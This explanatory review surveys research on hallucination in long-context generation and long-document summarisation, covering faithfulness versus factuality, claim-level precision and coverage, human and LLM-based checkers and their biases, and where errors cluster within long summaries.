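# Hallucination in long-context generation and long-document summarisation: what studies have found

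## What counts as a hallucination in long text, and how the errors add up

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by predicting it piece by piece from what came before. Researchers use the term hallucination for a claim the model makes that is not supported by the source it was given or, where there is no source, by established fact. Examples include an invented date in the summary of a report and a made-up award in a biography written from memory. Years of work have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tested a dozen models in simulated worlds, found that the leading ones were nearly faultless at reporting what they could observe directly, but errors of memory persisted.

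People now ask models to summarise long reports, write answers of several pages and keep up conversations over many messages. Hardly anyone checks every statement in twenty pages, as they could in a single paragraph. It is also easy to misjudge whether models become less accurate as the text gets longer, partly because studies define hallucination differently and partly because a longer text tends to contain more errors even if the error rate stays the same.

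### Faithful to the source, or true

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it described translations unrelated to the original sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) applied a related idea to summaries. Under its definition, a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the document, even if that part is true. One of its examples is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked to run for mayor of London. One model's summary correctly dated the election to 2016, but the article never mentioned the year.

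Faithfulness is how closely a text keeps to what its source supports, and factuality is how closely it agrees with established fact, regardless of the source. The year 2016 in the earlier example was factual but unfaithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a clearer example, in which the text provided to the model dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998. That answer is correct but still a hallucination by the standard of faithfulness. A summary that accurately repeats a mistake in its source is faithful but not factual.

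Maynez and colleagues noted that the field had no consensus on whether adding a true fact that is missing from the source counts as an error. They would accept such an addition if it improved the summary. The question rarely arose in their data, because more than 90% of the information that summaries added from outside the source was wrong. But they tested small models from 2020 that wrote single-sentence summaries. Current models store far more factual knowledge, so the share of true additions is probably higher now.

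Contradicting a source also differs from adding to it. Maynez and colleagues called an error intrinsic when the summary misuses material from the document (one system turned Sadiq Khan, a candidate in the article, into a "former London mayor") and extrinsic when the material comes from elsewhere (another renamed Goldsmith "Nigel"). Later work defines these terms differently. In *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), "extrinsic" means inconsistent with the model's training data, and an unsupported detail in a summary can count as intrinsic. The words "contradiction" and "addition" are less ambiguous. A checker can show a contradiction by finding one passage that conflicts with the claim, but to show an addition the checker must establish that no passage supports it, which takes more work as the source gets longer.

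Hallucination is harder to identify when the model has no source. Bang and colleagues separate it from factuality here too. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 says in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, the answer is false, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) accept this principle but point out that it is hard to apply, because a claim that disagrees with Wikipedia may still agree with another page in the training data. They therefore make the model cite its sources, which they then read. Studies of text written from memory mostly check claims against Wikipedia or a web search, so they measure factuality, even if they call it hallucination.

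Even with a source and a single definition, the measured hallucination rate depends heavily on what counts as support. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to check each claim in clinical notes that a model had written from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. When the judge accepted only what someone had explicitly said, it marked 35% of claims as hallucinated. When it also accepted synonyms and reasonable medical inferences, the rate for the same notes fell to 9%, compared with about 10% for human annotators. The looser standard explains only part of the drop, because the strict judge also missed facts recorded under a different heading of the note.

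### What the model reads as it writes

Models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A model's context consists of the instructions, any documents, the earlier messages and the text it has written so far. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Each step therefore depends on what the model has already written. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes this dependence formally. If the model writes a wrong date, the date stays in the context, and the model can correct it only by writing more text.

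Attention gives each token in the context a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next token. The weights add up to a fixed total, so a longer document divides the same total among more tokens. In practice, most tokens get almost none of it. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement on Llama-3, an open model from Meta, in which about 1,000 of 100,000 tokens received 96% of the weight. This is a problem only when a sentence that matters is among the other 99% of tokens, since most of a long document has no bearing on any particular word of the summary. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) raises the theoretical possibility that small errors in the weights can also accumulate over the length of the context.

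A study that finds more errors "with length" needs to specify whether the input, the output or the conversation grew, because each adds different material to the context. A longer input, from longer or additional documents, adds text written by someone else, usually text the model should rely on. A longer output adds the model's own text, including any mistakes. A longer conversation adds both kinds. In the simulated dialogues of Fan and colleagues, the model receives the entire exchange so far with each new question, so its earlier answers become part of its input.

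### Claims as the unit of counting

A long answer is rarely all right or all wrong, and neither are its sentences. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that a sentence by ChatGPT carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They therefore split a text into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and check these one at a time. ("Claim" means the same thing below.) Factual precision is the share that the chosen reference supports:

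factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the answer

The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that turn out to be unsupported. Some studies exclude claims that nobody could verify, so their rates depend on how many claims they excluded.

Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an output counts as a hallucination if any of its claims is false. In their invented example, a company reports revenue of $2.1 billion and misses expectations. The summary gives the revenue correctly, but says that the company beat expectations and that its chief executive praised the performance. Only one of the three claims is right, so factual precision is one third, and under the strict definition the whole summary is a hallucination. This definition suits a reader who needs a document with no false claims, but it is of little use for comparing a short text with a long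 one.

Min and colleagues split a text into claims and give each one equal weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong cause of death. Claims that are each true can also mislead when combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley", a name shared by more than one person, that scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim, even though the paragraph as a whole would mislead a reader.

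### More errors, or a higher rate of error

A finding that longer answers contain more hallucinations could mean that they contain more errors in total, that they are more likely to contain at least one error, or that each claim in them is more likely to be wrong. The model is less accurate in longer answers only if the third is true.

Suppose a model gets 2% of its claims wrong throughout a text, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, in 20 claims, and 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, in 100 claims. ChatGPT's biographies in the work of Min and colleagues contained about 35 claims in 155 words, so 100 claims would take only about 450 words. Reported error rates can be below 2% or far above it. Fan and colleagues cite rates of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family on LongFact, a set of questions about well-documented topics, and report about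 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search on their own, much harder questions.

If the error rate does rise, from 2% for the first 80 claims to 6% for the last 20, the average over the whole text is (80 × 2% + 20 × 6%) ÷ 100 = 2.8%. Someone who sees only this average would conclude that the model is slightly worse on long texts, when its error rate has tripled towards the end.

| Text | Average error rate | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
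|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims at 2% | 2% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 100 claims at 2% | 2% | 2 | 87% |
| 80 claims at 2%, then 20 at 6% | 2.8% | 2.8 | 94% |
| 100 claims at 2%, errors in runs of five | 2% | 2 | 33% |

To detect a rise in the error rate over the course of a text, researchers have to record where each error falls. They also need many texts, because even at an error rate of 6% per claim, the last 20 claims of a single answer contain no errors 29% of the time.

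The bottom row of the table concerns the formula's assumption that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong claim does not change the chance that the next is wrong. Multiplying 0.98 by itself is valid only under that assumption. If errors instead always came in runs of five, because one mistaken identity made the claims that followed from it wrong too, the 100 claims would form 20 blocks, each with a 2% chance of being entirely wrong. The expected number of errors would still be two, but the chance of at least one would drop from 87% to 33%. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the later studies that tested whether errors depend on one another.

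The same formula, applied to tokens, has had a career as an argument that language models must fail at length. If each token is wrong 1% of the time, the reasoning goes, a passage of 100 tokens is correct only 37% of the time, and longer ones soon approach zero. Arbuzov and colleagues, who trace this version to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, object that tokens are not alike. Most follow from grammar or from what the text has already settled, and by one measurement they cite only about 9% depend on distant context. They propose separate error rates for these key tokens and for the rest:

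P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where n is the number of tokens and k the number of key ones. With 1,000 tokens, 90 of them key, a 1% error rate on those and none elsewhere, the text is correct about 40% of the time; a uniform 1% would give 0.004%. They also hold that models often correct themselves midway, whereas *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

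The objection to a uniform error rate per token is sound. The further suggestion that k levels off as texts grow is less convincing for summaries and biographies, where every new fact adds at least one token that can be wrong. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Counting errors by claim avoids some of the difficulty because it excludes the easy tokens.

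Companies' own reports show how much the choice of measure matters. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), which describes the model's safety testing, gives both the share of claims with any error and the share of replies with at least one major error. In its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the older model o3 scored 12.7% on the first measure and 22.0% on the second, while gpt-5-thinking scored 4.5% and 4.8%. The newer model's error rate was therefore 65% lower on the first measure and 78% lower on the second. The o3 replies contained roughly nine claims each. If errors were independent and all of them counted, about 70% of such replies should contain at least one. The published 22.0% is much lower partly because it leaves out minor errors. It would be lower still if errors were concentrated in a few replies, but these figures cannot separate the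 two effects.

By the time of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the main measure of hallucination had become whether a reply contains any error, tested on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. OpenAI kept this measure for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rises with the length of the reply even when the error rate per claim stays the same. Both system cards adjust scores on a health benchmark for length, because longer answers have more chances to earn points, but they describe no such adjustment for hallucinations.

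### Precision and coverage

A model can raise its factual precision by saying less. Min and colleagues said so of their own score: a model that declines to answer, or offers fewer facts, may come out ahead. The missing half is coverage, also called recall, the share of the relevant source content that a text includes. *LongRecall* (2025) defines it as the mirror image of precision. One lists the facts that the text ought to contain and counts how many of them its claims convey:

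coverage = listed facts that the text conveys ÷ all listed facts

Suppose a report has 50 findings that matter. A summary that correctly states two of them and nothing else has 100% precision and 4% coverage. A summary that makes 50 claims, of which 45 convey different findings and five are false, has 90% precision and 90% coverage. Most readers would prefer the second summary despite its errors.

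Measuring coverage requires a list of every fact that a good answer should contain, which nobody can write for an open question. *Beyond Precision* (2026) notes that, for this reason among others, work on long answers has mostly measured precision, with some studies substituting a fixed target number of facts. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) instead used Formula 1 timing data, from which a program can derive every fact relevant to a decision such as when to change tyres, and asked models to explain the decision. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest precision of the six models, 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 0.82 and covered 0.84. Grok made about 4 claims per explanation and Claude about 12, so roughly half a claim per explanation was unsupported for Grok and two for Claude. Although Grok made far fewer errors,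 it came last on Santillana's combined score, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage.

These results come from one narrow domain, and Grok did worst in Portuguese. In English, it covered 0.84 of the facts and had the best combined score. Writing more doesn't guarantee coverage either. Asked for an open-ended recap of a whole race, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote at length but covered only 0.42 of the facts, and the data supported only 0.49 of its claims. When Santillana also asked five of the models to state every fact they could support, their average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

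## How human readers and automatic checkers find errors in long summaries

Precision and coverage both depend on judging correctly whether a source supports a claim. This takes longer with a novel than with a one-page source, because the relevant passage could be in any chapter. Some researchers have paid people who know the source well to check claims, and others have used language models. The two methods often give different results, so a published hallucination rate can depend on the checker as much as on the model that wrote the summary.

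### Readers who had already finished the book

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read the books for pleasure, because paying someone to read a novel just to check a summary of it is expensive. Through the freelance site Upwork, they found 14 native English speakers who had between them read 26 books, nearly all novels. The books averaged 121,000 tokens. Most had come out in 2023 or early 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

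Five models summarised each book in February 2024, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers labelled each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence from the book where they could. Readers were paid $200 per book to check its five summaries, which took about 11 hours.

Each model summarised a book in chunks and then merged the partial summaries. The chunk sizes differed greatly, and most of the books could fit whole in a single chunk of the largest size.

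| Summariser | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% |

The hallucination rate depends on whether partly supported claims count as hallucinations. GPT-4 had a rate of about 5%, clearly better than GPT-4 Turbo, if only unfaithful claims count, but both had a rate of about 20% if partly supported claims are included. Claude 3 Opus did best either way, but it also worked with the largest chunks, so its lead may not be due to the model alone. Only four of the 130 summaries consisted entirely of faithful claims.

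Kim and colleagues classified 205 of the unfaithful claims. About 39% misdescribed the state of a character or relationship and 32% got an event wrong. The rest mostly concerned causes, characters' thoughts or the book as a whole. One summary of the fantasy novel *Divine Rivals* described Roman Kitt's father pressing him to join the family business, but in the book the father pays bribes to get Roman his dream job. For half of the claims, the reader had to reason from several parts of the story to find the error, because no single passage directly contradicted the summary.

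The readers also commented on each summary as a whole. They complained of important omissions, most often of events, in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus and 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. These shares are minimums, because nobody had asked the readers to list every omission. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries dwelt too much on the end of the book. Pages outside the story, such as the acknowledgements, misled other models. GPT-4 Turbo, apparently prompted by a list of the author's social media accounts, added an Instagram influencer and a TikTok creator to its summary of a book not set in the modern world.

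For two of the books, a second person who had read them labelled 115 of the same claims, and the two readers agreed on 91.3%. Chance could explain much of that agreement, because most claims are faithful and two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 77% of the time. (The published kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.62.) The two readers disagreed on 10 claims, or about 9%. Readers called only 2% of Claude 3 Opus's claims unfaithful, and an error rate that low depends on a handful of judgement calls.

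### Ratings of newer models

All five of those models are now obsolete. The closest recent comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five collections of texts, including very long documents and sets of documents. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it. Summaries by people scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those by every model on both informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than people on coherence.

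A gap of half a point on a five-point scale does not measure how many claims were wrong, so we cannot use these results to work out how much models have improved since 2024. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also checked individual claims, using four automatic methods that look for support outside the source. Human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than model summaries, but these scores measure factuality rather than faithfulness to the source. In one collection, popular summaries of scientific papers, the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms. The human summaries there scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence, but recovered when outside knowledge counted too.

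Crowd workers may also not read long texts closely enough to rate them. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on annotations and planting an easy, visible error as an attention check. Only 24% of the workers passed, despite pilots, screening and a bonus for passing, while two language models, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, both passed. The paper concludes that crowd workers are unsuitable for judging longer inputs where the judgement may be subjective. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues monitored agreement between their raters, which guards against random answers, but raters who all skim could still agree by rewarding the same fluent prose.

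*Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that ratings of a whole summary behave like an average over its sentences, so a summary with one false sentence among many true ones can be rated faithful. If so, the problem should get worse as summaries get longer, since each error makes up a smaller part of the text. Labelling each claim separately, as the readers in *FABLES* did, avoids this but costs about $40 per summary.

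### What an automatic checker does

Most automatic checkers follow the claim-by-claim method. A language model first splits the text into claims. The checker then searches the source document, an encyclopedia or the web for evidence about each claim. A second model, or the same one with different instructions, classifies each claim as supported or unsupported by the evidence. The final score, called factual precision, is the share of claims that are supported.

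Any of these steps can go wrong. Suppose a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions *The Devil's Advocate* and adds that Taylor Hackford directed it. If the splitter produces the claim "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", the judge cannot identify the film. If the claim names the film but the search step returns only Flaherty's own Wikipedia page, the judge finds nothing about the director and marks a true claim as unsupported.

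Zhao and colleagues compared three checkers before using one of them to study longer answers. FActScore, by Min and colleagues, looks for evidence on a single Wikipedia page. SAFE, a later method, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards claims it classifies as irrelevant, and then runs five Google searches per claim. BAFE, their own method, starts with the Wikipedia page and runs one Google search only for claims that the page does not support.

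One study compared the accuracy of automatic checkers on 18 biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which contained 786 atomic facts. Three students with full internet access labelled every fact, and the majority decided its label. All three agreed on 685 facts.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Facts judged differently | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
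| FActScore | 69.97% | 236 | $0.02 | under 1 minute |
| SAFE | 84.48% | 122 | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.31% | 84 | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

FActScore undercounts supported facts mainly because one Wikipedia page rarely covers everything a biography mentions. It was designed to measure support from Wikipedia, while the students could use the whole internet. Part of the 30% disagreement therefore comes from a difference in what counts as evidence, as with the strict and lenient judges of clinical notes.

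More searching did not always help. When SAFE checked whether the film *City of God* had received four Academy Award nominations, its searches kept returning the same snippet, which mentioned "50 nominations" of all kinds, and it marked the true claim as false. BAFE found the right number with a single search. But BAFE's method is biased because it rechecks rejected facts and not accepted ones, so its second step can only lower the measured error rate.

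The facts in these biographies are also easy to check, because they are dates, titles and names that somebody has written down in one place. A claim that a character "is torn between" two duties is harder to check because it isn't stated in any one place.

### Checking a claim against a whole book

Kim and colleagues tested several automatic checkers on seven of the books in their study, using 723 claims that readers had marked clearly faithful or clearly unfaithful. One checker searched the book for the five passages worded most like the claim and gave them to GPT-4 Turbo. Another gave GPT-4 Turbo the quotations the readers had picked out. Others put the entire book into the model's context and asked about one claim at a time.

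Each checker's score is its F1 on the unfaithful claims, which is the harmonic mean of the share of unfaithful claims it caught and the share of the claims it flagged that were unfaithful. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.25 with passages found by search, 0.26 with the readers' quotations and 0.39 with the whole book. Claude 3 Opus with the whole book had the best score, 0.58. It caught 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 31 of the 654 faithful ones.

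The readers' own evidence helped little. Their quotations were often short and full of pronouns, and made sense to someone who remembered the story. Several readers said the only proper citation for a claim about a theme or the writing style would be the whole book.

Later studies built larger test sets by planting errors. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) started from expert summaries of book chapters that averaged 5,101 tokens. In about half of them, GPT-4o either added an invented sentence or rewrote one to contradict the original. Checkers had to decide whether each summary contained a hallucination. The study measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of altered summaries caught and the share of unaltered ones passed. Guessing gives 50%. RefChecker, which checks claims one at a time, scored 54%. GPT-4o-mini scored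 57% when asked about the whole summary, and a small model the researchers trained for the task scored 67%.

There are two reasons to doubt that last figure. The study's separate table of precision and recall implies a balanced accuracy of only about 53% for the same model, if both tables describe the same test. The model was also trained on GPT-4o's alterations, so it may have partly learned to recognise GPT-4o's added sentences without comparing them with the chapter. The other checkers' poor results do not have this problem, but they come from small models from 2024.

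*LongNovel* (August 2026) is more useful here because it varies the length of the source. Researchers from East China Normal University, the video company iQIYI and Tencent joined consecutive chapters of Chinese and English novels into texts of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. The test set has 600 summaries, half of which contain hallucinations. There are 200 summaries at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones. Some of the hallucinations are real errors by GPT-4o and two other models, and the researchers had models plant the rest in summaries written by people. Two annotators checked 204 of the summaries.

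The benchmark has eight types of error:

- wrong entities, such as one character's name in place of another's
- wrong numbers
- wrong relationships between characters
- statements turned into their opposite
- events that happened differently
- events in the wrong order
- false causes
- events that never happened

GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors in the order of events. To notice that two correctly reported events are in the wrong order, a checker must find both and work out which came first.

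Balanced accuracy fell with length for most of the models tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 76% at 16,000 tokens to 67% at 100,000, and DeepSeek-v3 fell by a similar amount. GPT-5.2 held steady until 64,000 tokens and then dropped to 74%, while DeepSeek-v4-flash rose from 79% to 83%. With only 100 summaries at the longest setting, each model's score there is uncertain by about eight points either way. Llama-3.1-8B scored zero at the two longest settings because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of doing the task, and the researchers counted every such reply as wrong.

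Attempts to improve the automatic checkers had mixed results. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 67% to 75% at 100,000 tokens but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 67% to 61%. A vote among three models did no better than DeepSeek-v4-flash alone. Training on similar examples raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 48% to 76%.

Checking a summary piece by piece could make the results much worse. In one method, the checker compared short segments of the summary with the matching part of the novel and rejected the whole summary if any segment failed, so each extra segment added another chance of a false alarm. With this method at 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-v3 flagged 92% of the hallucinated summaries and also 92% of the clean ones. GPT-5.2, which made fewer mistakes per segment, did about as well with this method as without it.

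*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports broadly similar results on a more recent benchmark of long documents. Specialised detectors still have ample room to improve, and simply asking a language model to judge works about as well.

### Where the evidence lies

An automatic checker's verdict can depend on where the evidence appears in its context. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, using GPT-4o to check five sets of summaries that people had already labelled. They moved the documents most similar to each summary to the beginning, middle or end of the input and changed nothing else, so a perfect checker would have given the same answers each time.

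GPT-4o's balanced accuracy shifted by 2.4 to 7.8 points, depending on the dataset, when the order of the documents changed. On average, the shift from its original score was largest when the important documents were in the middle, but the best position differed between datasets. The largest shift came from a set of only 90 summaries, where a few changed verdicts could move the score by several points. The study gives stronger evidence that document order affects the checker's accuracy than that any particular order is best.

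One way to keep the order of the documents from affecting the score is to check each summary sentence against every document separately and keep the highest score, since one supporting document is enough. Across eight datasets, this method averaged 63.3%, almost the same as the 64.1% for reading everything at once. It is less suited to summaries that combine sources, because a sentence that joins a fact from one document with a fact from another may not be fully supported by either. The same problem arises with the chapters of a novel. In one example from *LongNovel*, a summary says that a character named Su Qin knelt at his master's grave for three thousand years. It was the narrator who did that, several chapters before Su Qin appears. A checker that sees only the passage about the grave could easily mistake the narrator for Su Qin.

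A checker's accuracy can also depend on where the summary appears in the prompt. In the main experiments of *LongNovel*, the checker read the novel first and the summary last. Putting the summary first lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's balanced accuracy at 64,000 tokens from 68% to 40%, but GPT-5.2's only from 81% to 78%. Two studies that use the same model as a judge could therefore report different hallucination rates because their prompts are laid out differently.

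### How a checker's mistakes change the measured rate

A checker can miss hallucinations and can raise false alarms. If p is the true hallucination rate, h the share of hallucinated claims that the checker catches and f the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = h × p + f × (1 − p)

In *FABLES*, human readers judged 69 of 723 claims to be hallucinated, a rate of 9.5%. Claude 3 Opus, used as a checker, caught 41 of those 69 (59%) and wrongly flagged 31 of the 654 sound claims (4.7%). It therefore flagged 72 claims in total, or 10.0%. This is close to the readers' rate only because the 28 hallucinations it missed and the 31 sound claims it flagged nearly cancelled out. These errors no longer cancel when each summariser is considered separately.

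| Summariser | Claims | Rate according to readers | Rate according to Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 141 | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | 163 | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| Mixtral | 162 | 11.1% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 124 | 13.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 133 | 16.5% | 15.0% |

The readers ranked GPT-4 the second most faithful summariser, while the checker ranked it fourth. The numbers per model are small, but the formula implies a general tendency for the checker to make good and bad summarisers look more alike than they are. It overestimates the hallucination rate when hallucinations are rare, because false alarms outnumber misses, and underestimates it when they are common, because misses outnumber false alarms.

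The true rate is p = (measured rate − f) ÷ (h − f), but h and f must be known for the texts being checked. In this sample, the checker wrongly flagged 2% of Mixtral's sound claims and 7% of GPT-4's. Applying the same correction to every summariser would leave them in the same wrong order.

The same problem can produce a false finding about length. Suppose 20% of summaries contain a hallucination whether the source has 16,000 tokens or 100,000. The next table shows what four checkers would report if they caught hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged clean ones at the same rates as in *LongNovel*.

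| Checker | Caught / wrongly flagged, 16,000 tokens | Reported rate | Caught / wrongly flagged, 100,000 tokens | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 58% / 7% | 17% | 36% / 2% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% / 24% | 34% | 68% / 34% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% / 20% | 31% | 78% / 30% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 73% / 16% | 27% | 82% / 16% | 29% |

If the true hallucination rate were the same at both lengths, a researcher using DeepSeek-v3 would wrongly conclude that summaries of longer texts are about half as likely to contain a hallucination, while one using GPT-5.2 would wrongly conclude that they are considerably more likely to. Checker errors can also hide a real change. If the true rate doubled from 20% to 40% between the two lengths, the rate measured with DeepSeek-v3 would go from 17% to 16%.

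These figures are rough, because each percentage at 100,000 tokens comes from 50 summaries. Some of the false alarms may also be real errors. *LongNovel* counts a summary as clean if its consistency score is at least 3 out of 5, so a clean summary can still contain small errors. The clean summaries based on human writing also get longer, from about 900 words to 1,500, which gives a checker more sentences to flag. Whatever the exact figures, a study that uses an automatic checker to compare short and long texts needs some human labels at every length.

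### Leaderboards and summaries in everyday use

The best-known public ranking of summarisers by hallucination comes from Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools. Its original test used 1,000 articles. The current one uses more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and includes business as well as consumer material. The original ranking relied on HHEM, Vectara's own detection model, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Because such detectors have limits, Vectara's researchers have since developed FaithJudge, which shows a language model examples of hallucinations labelled by people and then asks it to judge new examples.

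The reliability of model rankings based on automatic detectors depends partly on how hard the cases are to judge. *FaithBench* (2025) collected summaries by ten models on which popular detectors had disagreed, and had experts label them. Most detectors were right only about half the time. Their accuracy on summaries in general could be higher, because the selection left out the cases on which they all agreed. But leading models now make few obvious mistakes, so the differences between them may depend on disputed cases like these.

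According to DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page, a third-party description, Vectara's articles range from 50 to 24,000 words. The published measures it lists are the hallucination rate, factual consistency, the share of articles a model summarised and the average length of its summaries. A single hallucination rate across all these lengths cannot show whether a model does worse on long articles, or whether two models with the same rate differ greatly on them.

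At least one ranking separated its results by length. Galileo, a company that makes tools for evaluating AI, tested 22 models on answering from short, medium and long documents, with 20 runs at each length. *Models Ranked for Hallucinations* reports that most models did best with medium-length documents, so their results did not simply get worse as the input grew. The test dates from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it measured answers to questions, not summaries. GPT-4o judged the answers at all three lengths, so some of the differences may be due to the judge.

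Test articles also differ from the documents people rely on at work. The clinical notes in *Beyond Literal Summarization* are closer, but a model wrote them for the study, so they don't show how often notes in patients' records contain errors. They do show that a checker can make large errors in a specialised field. If the human annotators' rate is right, the strict judge wrongly flagged at least 28% of the sound claims. The lenient judge, which could also look up drug names and diagnoses in medical reference works, came close to the human rate. But as with Claude 3 Opus and the novels, the judge and the annotators may have flagged different claims even though their averages were similar. A doctor correcting a note needs to know which sentences are wrong more than the average error rate.

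## Experiments on where in a long summary the errors fall

If errors cluster in one part of a summary, a reader with little time can check that part first. Researchers have looked for such clusters by comparing the openings of summaries with their endings, and by comparing how faithfully models report the beginning, middle and end of the source document.

### The last fifth of the summary

A 2025 experiment found that summaries become less faithful towards their end, a pattern the researchers named "Hallucinate at the Last". They tested four small models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. All four summarised Wikipedia articles, and Llama also summarised scientific preprints, medical papers and government reports. The inputs ranged from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

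The prompts asked each model for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and for long ones whose length grew with the input, from 200–250 words for 1,000 tokens to 1,600–2,000 words for 8,000. The long summaries were much shorter than requested. For Wikipedia articles of 7,000 tokens, the researchers asked for at least 1,400 words and got between 751 and 925 on average, depending on the model. Long outputs also often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, and the researchers excluded those that did from their results.

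To score a summary, they had Llama 3.1 8B split it into claims. HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's original ranking, then compared each claim with the source, one passage at a time. It produces an entailment score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely it is that the passage implies the claim. Each claim keeps its highest score, and the faithfulness of a stretch of text is the average over its claims:

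faithfulness = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ E(dⱼ, aᵢ)

where a₁ to aₙ are the claims, each dⱼ is a passage of the source and E is the entailment score.

The researchers divided each summary into five consecutive parts, or bins. Their measure, which they call sensitivity, is the gap between the average of the first four bins and the last bin. For the long summaries that GPT-4o mini wrote from 8,000 tokens of Wikipedia, the bins scored 0.76, 0.70, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.61:

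(0.76 + 0.70 + 0.72 + 0.69) ÷ 4 − 0.61 = 0.1075, or 10.8 points

Llama's gap in the same condition was 9.0 points. The paper's text and tables use opposite signs; here, as in the tables, a positive gap means that the ending scored lower. The same fall of 0.11 could come from one claim in nine losing all its support or from HHEM scoring every claim slightly lower, so a score of 0.61 does not mean that 39% of the claims were false.

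The next table gives each model's gap on Wikipedia articles, in points, averaged over the eight input lengths.

| Model | Short summaries | Long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

The researchers concluded that the drop is larger in longer summaries. It was about two points larger for Llama and Qwen, but slightly smaller for GPT-4o mini, and it almost disappeared for Mistral. Two points is also small compared with the variation in the data. Qwen's drop, for instance, was 11.0 points with 6,000-token inputs and 1.5 points with 7,000-token inputs.

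The drop is more surprising in the short summaries. GPT-4o mini's summaries of the 7,000-token articles averaged 172 words, so the last fifth was about 35 words, or one or two sentences. The model had written only about 140 words by then, which is hardly enough for it to drift. The drop seems to occur at the end of a summary, whatever its length.

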